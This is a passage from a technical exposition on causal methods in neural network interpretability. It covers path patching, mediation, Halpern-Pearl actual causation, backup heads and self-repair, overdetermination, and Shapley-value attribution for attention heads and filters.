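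Averaging a measure can also hide an effect, as with the head that favours the first name, but sometimes this is useful. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Components that favour common words affect the answer without storing any facts about animals. If half the prompts ask which animal is *smaller*, those contributions cancel in the average loss, but a circuit's real errors can cancel in the same way.

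### Total, direct and indirect effects

Even with a good output measure, a single score for a component combines its direct effect on the output with its indirect effect through later components. Mediation analysis separates the direct and indirect effects.

Suppose A affects the output y both directly and through a component B. Let a be A's usual value and a* its replacement. B(a) is the value B takes when A is a, and y(a, b) is the output when A is a and B is b. Then:

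- The *total effect* is y(a*, B(a*)) − y(a, B(a)). A changes, and B changes in response.
- The *direct effect* is y(a*, B(a)) − y(a, B(a)). A changes, but the experimenter holds B at its usual value.
- The *indirect effect* is y(a, B(a*)) − y(a, B(a)). A keeps its usual value, but B takes the value it would have had if A had changed.

The result of patching a head can have two names, depending on what we treat as the cause. Mueller, like many others, calls it the head's indirect effect. He treats the prompt as the cause and the head as the intermediate component, so the number is the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the head. If we treat the head as the cause, the same number is the head's total effect on the output.

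The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. Suppose B copies A, and y is an AND gate with both as inputs. Changing A from 1 to 0 has a total effect of −1, and the direct and indirect effects are also −1 each, because setting either input to 0 turns y off. If y is an OR gate, the total effect is still −1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

### Path patching

*Path patching* applies this idea to networks by changing the signal along one route and leaving the other routes alone. Wang and colleagues developed it to work out how the heads in their IOI circuit affect one another. To measure the effect of a sending head on a receiving component, the experimenter does the following:

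1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the outputs of all the heads.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the sending head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's corrupted output in place. Hold all the other heads at their original values, and record what the receiver would compute from these inputs.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver computes normally.

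The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the route from sender to receiver. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues use the final residual stream as the receiver.

Their "direct" effect includes any route from the head to the output that passes only through MLPs, because step 3 holds the heads fixed but lets the MLPs recompute. The scores for the name mover heads therefore exclude what they do through other heads, but don't separate what they write straight to the logits from what they do through MLPs.

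Ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that affects the output through a second component from one that affects it directly while the second component adjusts the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases *mediation* and *amplification or calibration*. Path patching can tell them apart, because cutting the direct route has no effect in pure mediation.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

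G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. Numbering the copies gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The experimenter tests whether the route through both layers matters by replacing x₃ with another input and leaving the other three copies alone. Every extra layer doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, so there are 2²⁴ routes, or nearly 17 million, even if we treat each as a single block. Researchers therefore usually start with a hypothesis about which routes matter and replace the input to all the rest.

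Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known explanation of *induction heads*, which help a model repeat a sequence from earlier in its input. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan". According to the simplest explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head in the second layer then attends to a token marked as following "N" and copies it.

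An attention head has three inputs, and this explanation specifies what each should depend on. The *query*, which determines what the head looks for, should depend only on the current token. The *key*, which the head matches against the query, should come only from the head that marks the previous token. The *value*, which the head copies, should depend only on the token at that position.

The experiment used a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced every other route into its two induction heads with signals from unrelated text and measured how much the loss changed on each token. They scored each claim on a scale where 100% means the loss always matches the original model's and 0% means the explanation is no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing. The claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about keys 53.3% and the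 claim about queries 48.7%. All three together scored only 28.2%.

They then let the first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens, which the simplest explanation leaves out. This raised the score to 86.2% for values, 72.6% for queries, and 48.6% for the complete explanation. The simplest explanation included the right heads but omitted many of the routes by which they get their information.

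### A cause with no total effect

Suppose A writes −2 directly to a logit and also causes B to write +2 to the same logit. The rest of the model contributes 5.

| Run | A's direct contribution | B's contribution | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −2 | +2 | 5 | |
| A ablated | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only A's direct route cut | 0 | +2 | 7 | +2 |
| Only the route through B cut | −2 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

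A's total effect is zero because its two routes cancel. Restoring A in a corrupted run also changes nothing, so a search that combines removal and restoration still misses A. The AND, OR and adder gates don't cover this case, because in all three an active input can never lower the output.

Path patching finds both routes, but the result depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed. If B is an attention head, Wang and colleagues' procedure holds B at +2, and the direct effect of removing A is +2. If B is an MLP, their procedure lets B recompute, and the "direct" effect is zero. A researcher who reports a direct effect therefore has to say which components stayed fixed.

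Counterfactual dependence is not transitive here, since B depends on A and the logit depends on B, but the logit doesn't depend on A. Ned Hall's example of the hiker has the same structure, because the boulder threatens the hiker's life directly but saves it indirectly by making him duck.

Halpern set out conditions under which dependence does carry through a chain from A to B to C. In Mueller's version, A has two possible values, a₁ and a₂, and:

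- A = a₁ leads to B = b₁, and B = b₁ leads to C = c₁.
- A = a₂ leads to B = b₂, and A = a₂ and B = b₂ together lead to C = c₂.
- c₁ and c₂ are different.

The hiker's case fails the last condition because he lives with or without the boulder. Mueller calls these conditions necessary and sufficient, although the title of Halpern's 2016 paper describes them only as sufficient.

Mueller doubts that neural networks often meet these conditions, because many other neurons also influence B. That is a good reason if A has to determine B whatever the other neurons do. On a single fixed prompt, however, the other inputs are fixed too, so each choice of A leads to one value of B and one value of C. The only condition left to check is whether C changes when A does. The experimenter can test this by intervening on A and letting B respond, but can't infer it from separate tests of the two links.

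Halpern also gives two stricter conditions that together allow this inference. A must be able to produce every possible value of B, and every route from A to C must pass through B. If C depends on B, some other value of B would change C. A can produce that value, and no other route can cancel the result, so C depends on A. The hiker's case fails the second condition because the boulder can also affect him without going through his decision to duck.

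Single neurons and heads seldom meet the second condition. The whole residual stream does, but a single head can change it only in certain directions, so a chain from the head through the stream may fail the first condition. If the answer depends only on other directions, it doesn't depend on the head, even though the stream depends on the head and the answer depends on the stream.

### Tracing the causes of an intermediate feature

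Samuel Marks and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for components that affect its final answer, and found two mechanisms that work together when the model continues a numbered list. One is a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in an ordered sequence, and the other copies earlier elements of the list. Mueller later studied the succession feature and found causes that this search had missed.

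Marks and colleagues had measured effects on the log-probability of the next token, and Mueller used the same method and data to measure effects on the feature's activation instead. Besides the chain from single numbers to increasing sequences, the new search found a second chain that starts from punctuation. Features in the first layer respond to any comma, those in the next layer respond only to commas in lists of numbers, and those in the layer after that respond to both the commas and the items in such lists.

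These results also changed the description of the succession feature, which Marks and colleagues had linked to a general mechanism for ordered lists. The features that lead into it are mostly about numbers, so Mueller concludes that it is primarily sensitive to numeric succession. The difference could matter for predicting how the model will continue a list of weekdays.

The case doesn't show why the first search missed the earlier features. Their effects on the answer may have cancelled, as in the example with A and B, or may have been too small to pass the cutoff. The method is also approximate. There were nearly 600,000 features to consider, so Mueller estimated their effects from gradients and kept only those whose estimates exceeded a chosen cutoff. He labelled the features by hand and describes the case as an anecdote.

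### Missing causes or keeping too many

A search that keeps every local cause has the opposite problem, because the circuit soon becomes too large to understand. Mueller's search also found features that respond to numbers in a particular citation format. These features influence the succession feature on his data, but that data contained many such citations, so the features may reflect the dataset more than how the model usually counts.

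An engineer who only wants to edit or prune a model can often ignore local causes, but Mueller thinks a researcher who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs needs at least some of them. To keep their number manageable, he suggests searching over more varied text, so that features specific to one format affect the average less, and testing the circuit on data that differs from the search data in controlled ways.

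Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, look for whole routes instead of single connections, and cite Mueller's argument as a reason. They search GPT-2 small for routes that appear on many prompts requiring a skill, such as repeating an earlier sequence, and that disappear when they alter the prompts to remove the need for the skill.

The computation needed to test routes grows exponentially with their length, so Chen and colleagues first reduce the network by deleting connections one at a time. They keep each deletion that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. This makes the search feasible but brings back part of the problem. If A's two routes cancel, or if another component can do the same job, this step may delete a connection in a real route before that route can be tested.

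## Redundant and backup components

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle, and the bottle shatters. Both aim perfectly, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. Ablating one throw at a time therefore gives each throw an importance score of zero, even though the bottle would be intact if neither had thrown.

Philosophers tell this story in two versions. In *overdetermination*, the rocks hit at the same moment and both act as causes, though either would be enough by itself. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, while Billy's throw is only a backup, and his rock flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Single ablations give zero in both versions, so they can't show whether Billy's throw contributed anything.

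Mueller describes how two neurons could overdetermine the activity of a later unit whose output levels off at high inputs. Suppose the unit applies the logistic function, each neuron adds 8 to its input, and the input is otherwise −4:

| Active neurons | Input to the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 0.99999 |
| One | 4 | 0.98 |
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |

Removing either of two neurons alone lowers the output by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.98. A search that removes one neuron at a time and keeps only those with effects above 0.05 discards both.

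The two neurons may also have different functions. In Mueller's example, one detects geography terms, the other detects political terms, and both activate a neuron that predicts country names. If every prompt in a narrow dataset contains both kinds of term, ablating either neuron may have very little effect. More varied prompts would reveal the effects of both neurons.

### Backup heads and self-repair

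Mueller classes the backup heads in the IOI circuit as preemption. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that don't usually copy the right name began to do so. Ablating one of these *backup name mover heads* in the intact model would not reveal this role, so the experimenter has to ablate the regular name mover heads first.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They found this Hydra effect even in models trained without dropout, which would be an obvious explanation because it favours networks with spare components. They also found that late MLP layers push down the score of the most likely next token.

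Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied *self-repair*, in which later components make up for an ablated attention head. One way to measure it is to compare the head's direct effect on the output with its total effect. If the direct effect is 3 and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 1, later components have made up for the other 2. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was imperfect and varied a great deal between prompts.

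They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it, and neither requires a backup component. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the logits. Suppose the stream measures 6 in the direction of the right answer, half of it from one head, and 8 at right angles to that direction. Its length is 10, so after rescaling to length 1, the part in the answer's direction is 0.6. Without the head, that part is 3 and the length is about 8.5, so rescaling gives 0.35. Dividing by the old length would have given 0.30. Rescaling therefore restores about a sixth of the loss, although no component has changed what it writes.

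The other mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and some later neurons respond by subtracting 1. Ablating the head removes the 3, but the neurons then have nothing to erase and stop subtracting 1, so the logit falls by only 2. No other component could have produced the answer in the head's place, even though a third of the loss appears to have been repaired.

Newer measurements suggest that such erasure is routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so layers tended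 to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, it emerged gradually during pretraining.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its usual size. The next layer counteracted the contribution more strongly when it was doubled, and wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution when it was removed, especially in the earlier layers. They also found that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely. Ablating one of these directions may have a total effect close to zero even without any backup, because the next layer would have removed it anyway.

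The adjacent-layer pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't explain that model's backup heads. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that ordinary inputs do not produce, and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

### A definition of an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of an actual cause to handle cases like Suzy and Billy. It starts from counterfactual dependence, which lawyers call the *but-for* test, and lets us hold other variables fixed while we apply the test.

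They published a first version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. The newest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome when three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There are some other variables W and some alternative values x′ such that, if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values, the outcome does not occur.
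- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

W can be empty, in which case AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. So if ablating a single component changes the outcome, that component's activation is a cause under all three versions. AC3 removes irrelevant additions from causes. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

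The earlier versions let us set W to values it did not actually have. If we suppose that Billy never threw, Suzy's throw passes the but-for test, but Billy's throw also passes if we suppose that Suzy never threw. To avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause, the earlier versions add a sufficiency condition. With W at its imagined values, X = x must still produce the outcome, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy never threw, the bottle survives.

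The modified version needs no such condition, because W always keeps its actual values. It also implies that the boulder, which is a cause of the hiker's survival under Lewis's theory, is not one. The hiker did duck, and if we hold that fixed, he lives with or without the boulder.

### Two small networks

Suppose both inputs to an OR gate, y = max(A, B), are 1. Setting A to 0 leaves y at 1, even if we hold B at its actual value of 1. A is therefore not a cause under the modified definition, and neither is B. Setting both to 0 changes y, so the pair is a cause, and Halpern calls each input *part of a cause*. Under the earlier versions of the definition, we may set B to 0 first. Then y depends on A, so A is a cause by itself, and the same argument applies to B.

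Halpern sees merit in each result. In ordinary speech we would call each input to the OR gate a cause, as the earlier versions do. But the modified version distinguishes the OR gate from the AND gate, because it counts each input as a cause by itself only for the AND gate.

Now add a suppressed backup. A is the main component, R is 1 when the backup has the information it needs, and B is the backup's output:

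B = R × (1 − A),  y = max(A, B)

| Intervention | A | R | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set R to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set R to 0 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating A alone has no effect on y because the backup takes over. If B is held at its actual value of 0, the backup can't take over and y depends on A, so A is a cause. No choice of W makes R a cause. A corresponds to Suzy's throw, R to Billy's throw, and B to Billy's rock hitting the bottle.

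A restoration test would not distinguish A from R. In a corrupted run where both are 0, restoring either one brings y back to 1, although R contributed nothing in the clean run. Chen, Yang and colleagues assigned some connections to OR gates because only restoration found them, so some of those connections may be preempted backups.

Even a plain OR gate can contain a hidden backup. Here are two ways to compute it with one ReLU neuron:

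y = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

y = A + max(0, B − A)

Both formulas give the same output for all four combinations of inputs. When A and B are both on, each input has a single-ablation score of zero, and the neuron is at 0 in both networks. In the first network, holding the neuron at 0 fixes y at 1, so A and B are a cause only as a pair. In the second, holding the neuron at 0 and setting A to 0 turns y off, so A is a cause and B is not. The second network's neuron acts like a backup because it is active only when B is on and A is off.

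Halpern discusses the same structure using lightning and a dropped match, either of which would start a forest fire. He argues that the verdict on causation should depend on whether our causal model includes variables for how the fire started, because including them suggests that we care about the mechanism. In a neural network, the neuron exists whether or not we care about it, but a researcher who treats the whole layer as one unit cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

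### Freezing the rest of the network

Researchers hold the backup at its actual value when they freeze downstream components during an ablation, as in path patching. This stops the backup heads from responding, so the ablation measures what a name mover head contributed directly on that run. If the backups are allowed to respond, it measures how much the model would lose if the head were deleted. The two results can differ greatly and both be correct.

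But freezing all the other heads is only one choice of W. If a head affects the answer only through a later head, freezing the later head blocks the effect. AC2 is satisfied if any choice of W reveals a dependence, so a head with zero direct effect may still be a cause.

Freezing can also create doubtful causes. Halpern gives an example from Ned Hall in which an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train would have arrived either way. But suppose the model has a variable for whether the train goes down the left-hand track. If we freeze that variable at its actual value, "no", and set the switch to the left, the train doesn't arrive, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival.

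A head that only selects which of two equivalent later heads carries a signal would give the same result. If the experimenter freezes the unused later head, the network loses the answer when the selecting head is removed. The equations have the same form as those of the backup network with R fixed at 1, so no definition based on the equations alone can treat the two cases differently. Halpern separates them by also considering which situations are normal. For example, a train failing to go left when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened, so that situation shouldn't count. This is hard to apply to most attention heads because, as with the choice of baseline, they have no obvious normal state for comparison.

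### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a different account in 1965. Suppose a short circuit causes a house fire. The short circuit and some flammable material nearby were enough together to start the fire, but neither was enough alone. The house could also have burned down for some other reason, so this combination was not necessary. Mackie called a cause like the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient* condition.

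The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a related test called NESS, for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. The law needs a test like this when two people separately start fires that merge and destroy a house. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither person is responsible under the but-for test.

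In the OR gate, A = 1 is a one-element sufficient set, so A is a cause, and so is B. The suppressed backup is harder because R = 1 guarantees that y is 1, whether the signal comes from A or B, so R also seems to pass. Wright handles preemption by requiring a sufficient set to include whatever the causal process needed along the way. Billy's throw was sufficient only if the bottle was still there when his rock arrived, and it wasn't. Likewise, R can produce the output only through B = 1, but B was 0.

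With that restriction, NESS comes close to the Halpern-Pearl account. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) defines causes using NESS and gives conditions under which this definition is equivalent to the earlier Halpern-Pearl one. All the examples in Halpern and Pearl's own work meet these conditions. Every cause under the NESS-based definition is a single condition, so unlike the 2015 definition, it can't give the pair as the cause on the OR gate.

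Circuit research already uses an idea similar to NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). A faithful circuit is roughly a sufficient set when everything outside it is set to the baseline, and a head is a necessary element if the circuit fails without it. When one head can replace another, several small circuits may each work. A researcher applying NESS would therefore look for all of them and count a head as a cause if it is necessary to at least one and performed its function in the original run.

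### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the original Halpern-Pearl definition to give a *degree of responsibility*. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change from their actual values to make the outcome depend on the candidate.

In their example, someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0. For one supporter's vote to become decisive, five others must switch sides, making the result 6–5, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result had been 6–5 to begin with, each of the six supporters would have had a responsibility of 1.

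We can apply the same formula to the small networks and to the earlier example of 100 active neurons whose next layer responds only when their average is above 0.5.

| Component | Effect of ablating it alone | Modified definition | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input to an AND gate | 1 | Cause | 1 |
| Either input to an OR gate | 0 | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| A, with a suppressed backup | 0 | Cause | 1 |
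| R, which supplies the backup | 0 | Not a cause | 0 |
| One of the 100 neurons | 0 | Part of a cause | 1/50 |

A has full responsibility because B's actual value is already 0, so holding B there requires no change and k is 0. One of the 100 neurons matters only after we switch off 49 others. Responsibility distinguishes four cases that get the same score from single ablation. Responsibility scores, like removal scores but unlike Shapley values, are not shares of the credit.

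### The cost of finding actual causes

An exact search has to consider each component as part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or responding normally, which gives 3ⁿ combinations for n components. This is about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 components and 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, even if each head has only one alternative value.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* gives an algorithm that rules out large groups of combinations at once. It found every minimal cause in models with up to 28 variables within 180 seconds per case. The variables were input features, such as a loan applicant's income, not parts of the network. In 68.7% of the cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first would usually give an incomplete answer.

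Identifying causes is difficult partly because of how a cause is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) describes earlier work showing that deciding whether something is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete when every variable has two values. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The paper proves that the problem belongs to a harder class under the updated definition. Halpern's modified definition makes the problem easier than either earlier version does, but it remains hard in general.

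Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. They estimate a score, the average dependence over many choices of W, rather than checking whether any choice reveals a dependence. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive only for actual causes. However, a finite sample can miss a dependence that appears for only a few choices of W.

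Mueller points out that preemption is easier to find than overdetermination, because the experimenter can ablate the components already found and see which others become important. With overdetermination, there may be no component to start from. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 ablations, and testing every triple would take 487,344. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, which adds the most useful component to a set at each step. But if ablating each component alone has no effect, a greedy search based on ablation has no basis for choosing the first one.

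### How common is overdetermination?

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy was common, since engineers could prune models without losing much performance. But he expected the effects of most parallel causes to add up, so an ablation could detect each cause separately.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best newer evidence. Lietzow and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images, using pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colours. Shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, a model has to ignore the picture to answer "red". They kept the pictures on which each model succeeded, used patching to find a small group of heads that supported these answers, then zeroed the heads together and separately.

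| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures tested | 212 | 121 |
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by zeroing the whole group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Share of those flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |
| Answers flipped by the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |

General damage is an unlikely explanation, because zeroing the same groups flipped only 2.4% and 0.8% of answers when the question was about the colour in the picture. Counting flipped answers after single ablations would greatly underestimate the importance of most of the 21 heads in Qwen-VL, but in PaliGemma it would identify one head with a very large effect.

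But the 85.5% figure doesn't establish overdetermination. Ablating a single head still reduced the right answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 5.2 logits, and each of 21 heads contributes 0.5 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 4.7, so the answer stays the same, but removing 11 changes the answer. No head alone is enough to produce "red", so this is more like an 11–0 election than two rocks hitting a bottle. Every head has an effect on the logit difference, as Mueller predicted.

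The experiment was also unlikely to find pure overdetermination, because Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads by the effects of patching each one individually. They may have missed heads that matter only in combination.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured combined effects more directly. He ablated sparse autoencoder features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. For three features, he divided the size of their joint effect by the sum of their separate effects:

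R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

Here d is the standardised change in a later feature. A ratio of 1 means the effects are additive. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs in earlier work and 0.59 for triples of features from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with group size, though he tested only eight triples in one model.

This conclusion is doubtful if "redundancy" means overdetermination, which should push the ratio above 1. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, ablating either one alone has no effect and ablating both has a large one, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. On an AND gate, ablating either input or both has an effect of 1, so the ratio is 0.5. A chain in which one feature activates the next also gives 0.5. Kendiukhov's triples contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so chains are a plausible explanation.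 The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, which suggests that overdetermination was rare among the features he tested.

Neither study overturns Mueller's 2024 assessment. Backup heads and partial self-repair have much better support than strict overdetermination. In many apparent cases of redundancy, the components' effects add together, but a yes-or-no outcome hides this. To show that two components overdetermine an output, an experimenter would need to find that removing either one alone leaves the logits almost unchanged, that removing both changes them substantially, and that each can produce the output without the other. The experimenter would also need to repeat the single removals with later heads and neurons frozen at their original values. If removing one component then changes the output, a backup had been hiding its effect.

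## Dividing credit among components that interact

To detect overdetermination, an experimenter has to ablate components together as well as individually. But ablating a group gives one score for the group, and researchers usually want a score for each component. Several methods therefore ablate many combinations and use the results to work out how much each component contributes.

### The Shapley value

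The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the best-known of these methods in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among players who earn it together but contribute different amounts. In a network, the players are components. The payoff V(S) is the output measure, such as accuracy, when the components in the set S run normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. The experimenter still has to choose a baseline for those ablations.

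The Shapley value of component i is its average effect on V when it joins a set:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here n is the number of components, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. |S| is the number of components in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i. The formula averages i's effect over all sets of each size, then gives every size equal weight.

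Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, list the properties of this formula. No other formula has all four:

- *Null player.* A component that never changes V, whichever others are present, scores zero.
- *Symmetry.* Two components that always change V by the same amount get the same score.
- *Additivity.* If V is the sum of two measures, a component's score is the sum of its scores on each.
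- *Efficiency.* The scores add up to the difference between V with every component present and V with none.

With only two components, the formula becomes

φ_A = ½[V({A}) − V(∅)] + ½[V({A, B}) − V({B})]

With two components, A and B, A's Shapley value is the average of the effect of restoring A while B is broken and the effect of removing A while B is intact. On an AND gate, restoring A has an effect of 0 and removing it has an effect of 1. On an OR gate, these effects are 1 and 0, and on an adder both are ½. Each component therefore scores ½ in all three cases.

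The inputs to an OR gate therefore no longer score zero, as they do under single ablation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to single ablation mainly for this reason. They also claim to prove that single-ablation scores can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, but the adder is a counterexample. Single ablation and Shapley values both give each of its inputs ½, and they agree whenever the components' effects add.

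### Telling redundancy from joint necessity

A score of ½ doesn't reveal whether a component has a substitute or needs a partner. The missing information is in the *interaction* between the two components:

V({A, B}) − V({A}) − V({B}) + V(∅)

A's Shapley value is the average of its removal and restoration effects, and the interaction is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. Together, the Shapley value and the interaction therefore contain the same information as the two tests.

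| How the output depends on A and B | Neither present | One present | Both present | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| OR gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Adder | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Cancelling pair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

In the last row, A and B push the output in opposite directions, so the network works with both or neither but fails with only one. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses a similar pair to illustrate the interactions that the Shapley formula takes into account. The formula includes all four runs, but removing A has an effect of 1 and restoring it has an effect of −1, so A's score is zero and only the interaction shows that the two components matter.

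For larger groups, Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, gives the general formula. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a group T is the part of V that no smaller group accounts for:

Δ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) V(S), summed over every S contained in T

A component's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of all groups that include it, each divided by the group's size. An input to the OR gate gets 1 for itself and half of −1 for the pair, for a total of ½.

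The sign of a dividend is easy to interpret only for pairs. If any one of three components is enough for the output, the dividend is +1 for each single component, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. The triple's dividend is also +1 if all three components are necessary, so it isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

Bouchaffra reports that every triple of heads he measured in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative dividend, and interprets this as redundancy. This is weak evidence, because he calculated the dividends from the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the heads' attention patterns on 500 maths problems, rather than by ablating the heads. His formula for pairs also has the opposite sign from his general formula. Nearly all the pairs he shows for BERT have a dividend of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value possible with 500 examples. Heads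 would reach this value if almost every problem produced a different attention pattern, whether or not the heads were redundant.

### Scoring 17,216 filters

Computing the exact Shapley value requires V for every possible set of components, which means 2ⁿ runs for n components. Ghorbani and Zou made the Shapley value practical for large image classifiers. One of their networks was Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its components were 17,216 filters, each detecting one pattern across the image. Ghorbani and Zou ablated a filter by fixing its output at its mean, and used the network's accuracy as V.

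Their method estimates the average by sampling. The program shuffles the filters into a random order, removes them one at a time, and records how much each removal lowers V. The average drop over many shuffles approaches the filter's Shapley value. They saved time in two ways:

- Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the program stops and counts the remaining filters' effects in that shuffle as zero.
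- The program keeps sampling a filter only while it is unclear whether the filter belongs in the top 100. This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after the problem of choosing which slot machine to play next.

Each shortcut made the calculation roughly ten times faster. In a smaller network, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000.

A few filters had very high scores. Removing the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The high-scoring filters were more common in the early layers, where damage disrupts everything computed later, so these results don't mean that the top 20 filters do most of the classifying.

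Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair networks. They took a network that identified gender from photographs of faces, scored its filters by accuracy on a racially balanced set, and removed those with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. They also scored the filters of Inception-v3 by how much each one helped an attacker who makes small changes to images to cause errors. Removing 16 filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. The network was still vulnerable to a new attack designed by someone who knew which filters were missing.

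### Shapley values for attention heads

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, computed Shapley values for the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They had fine-tuned the model on English examples of a task and wanted to find heads that interfered with other languages. The sign of a head's Shapley value separates harmful heads from helpful ones.

Removing the nine heads with negative scores for Chinese raised accuracy from 73.5% to 77.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy on labelling parts of speech in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. One head in the sixth layer had a positive score for Swahili and strongly negative scores for all 14 other languages.

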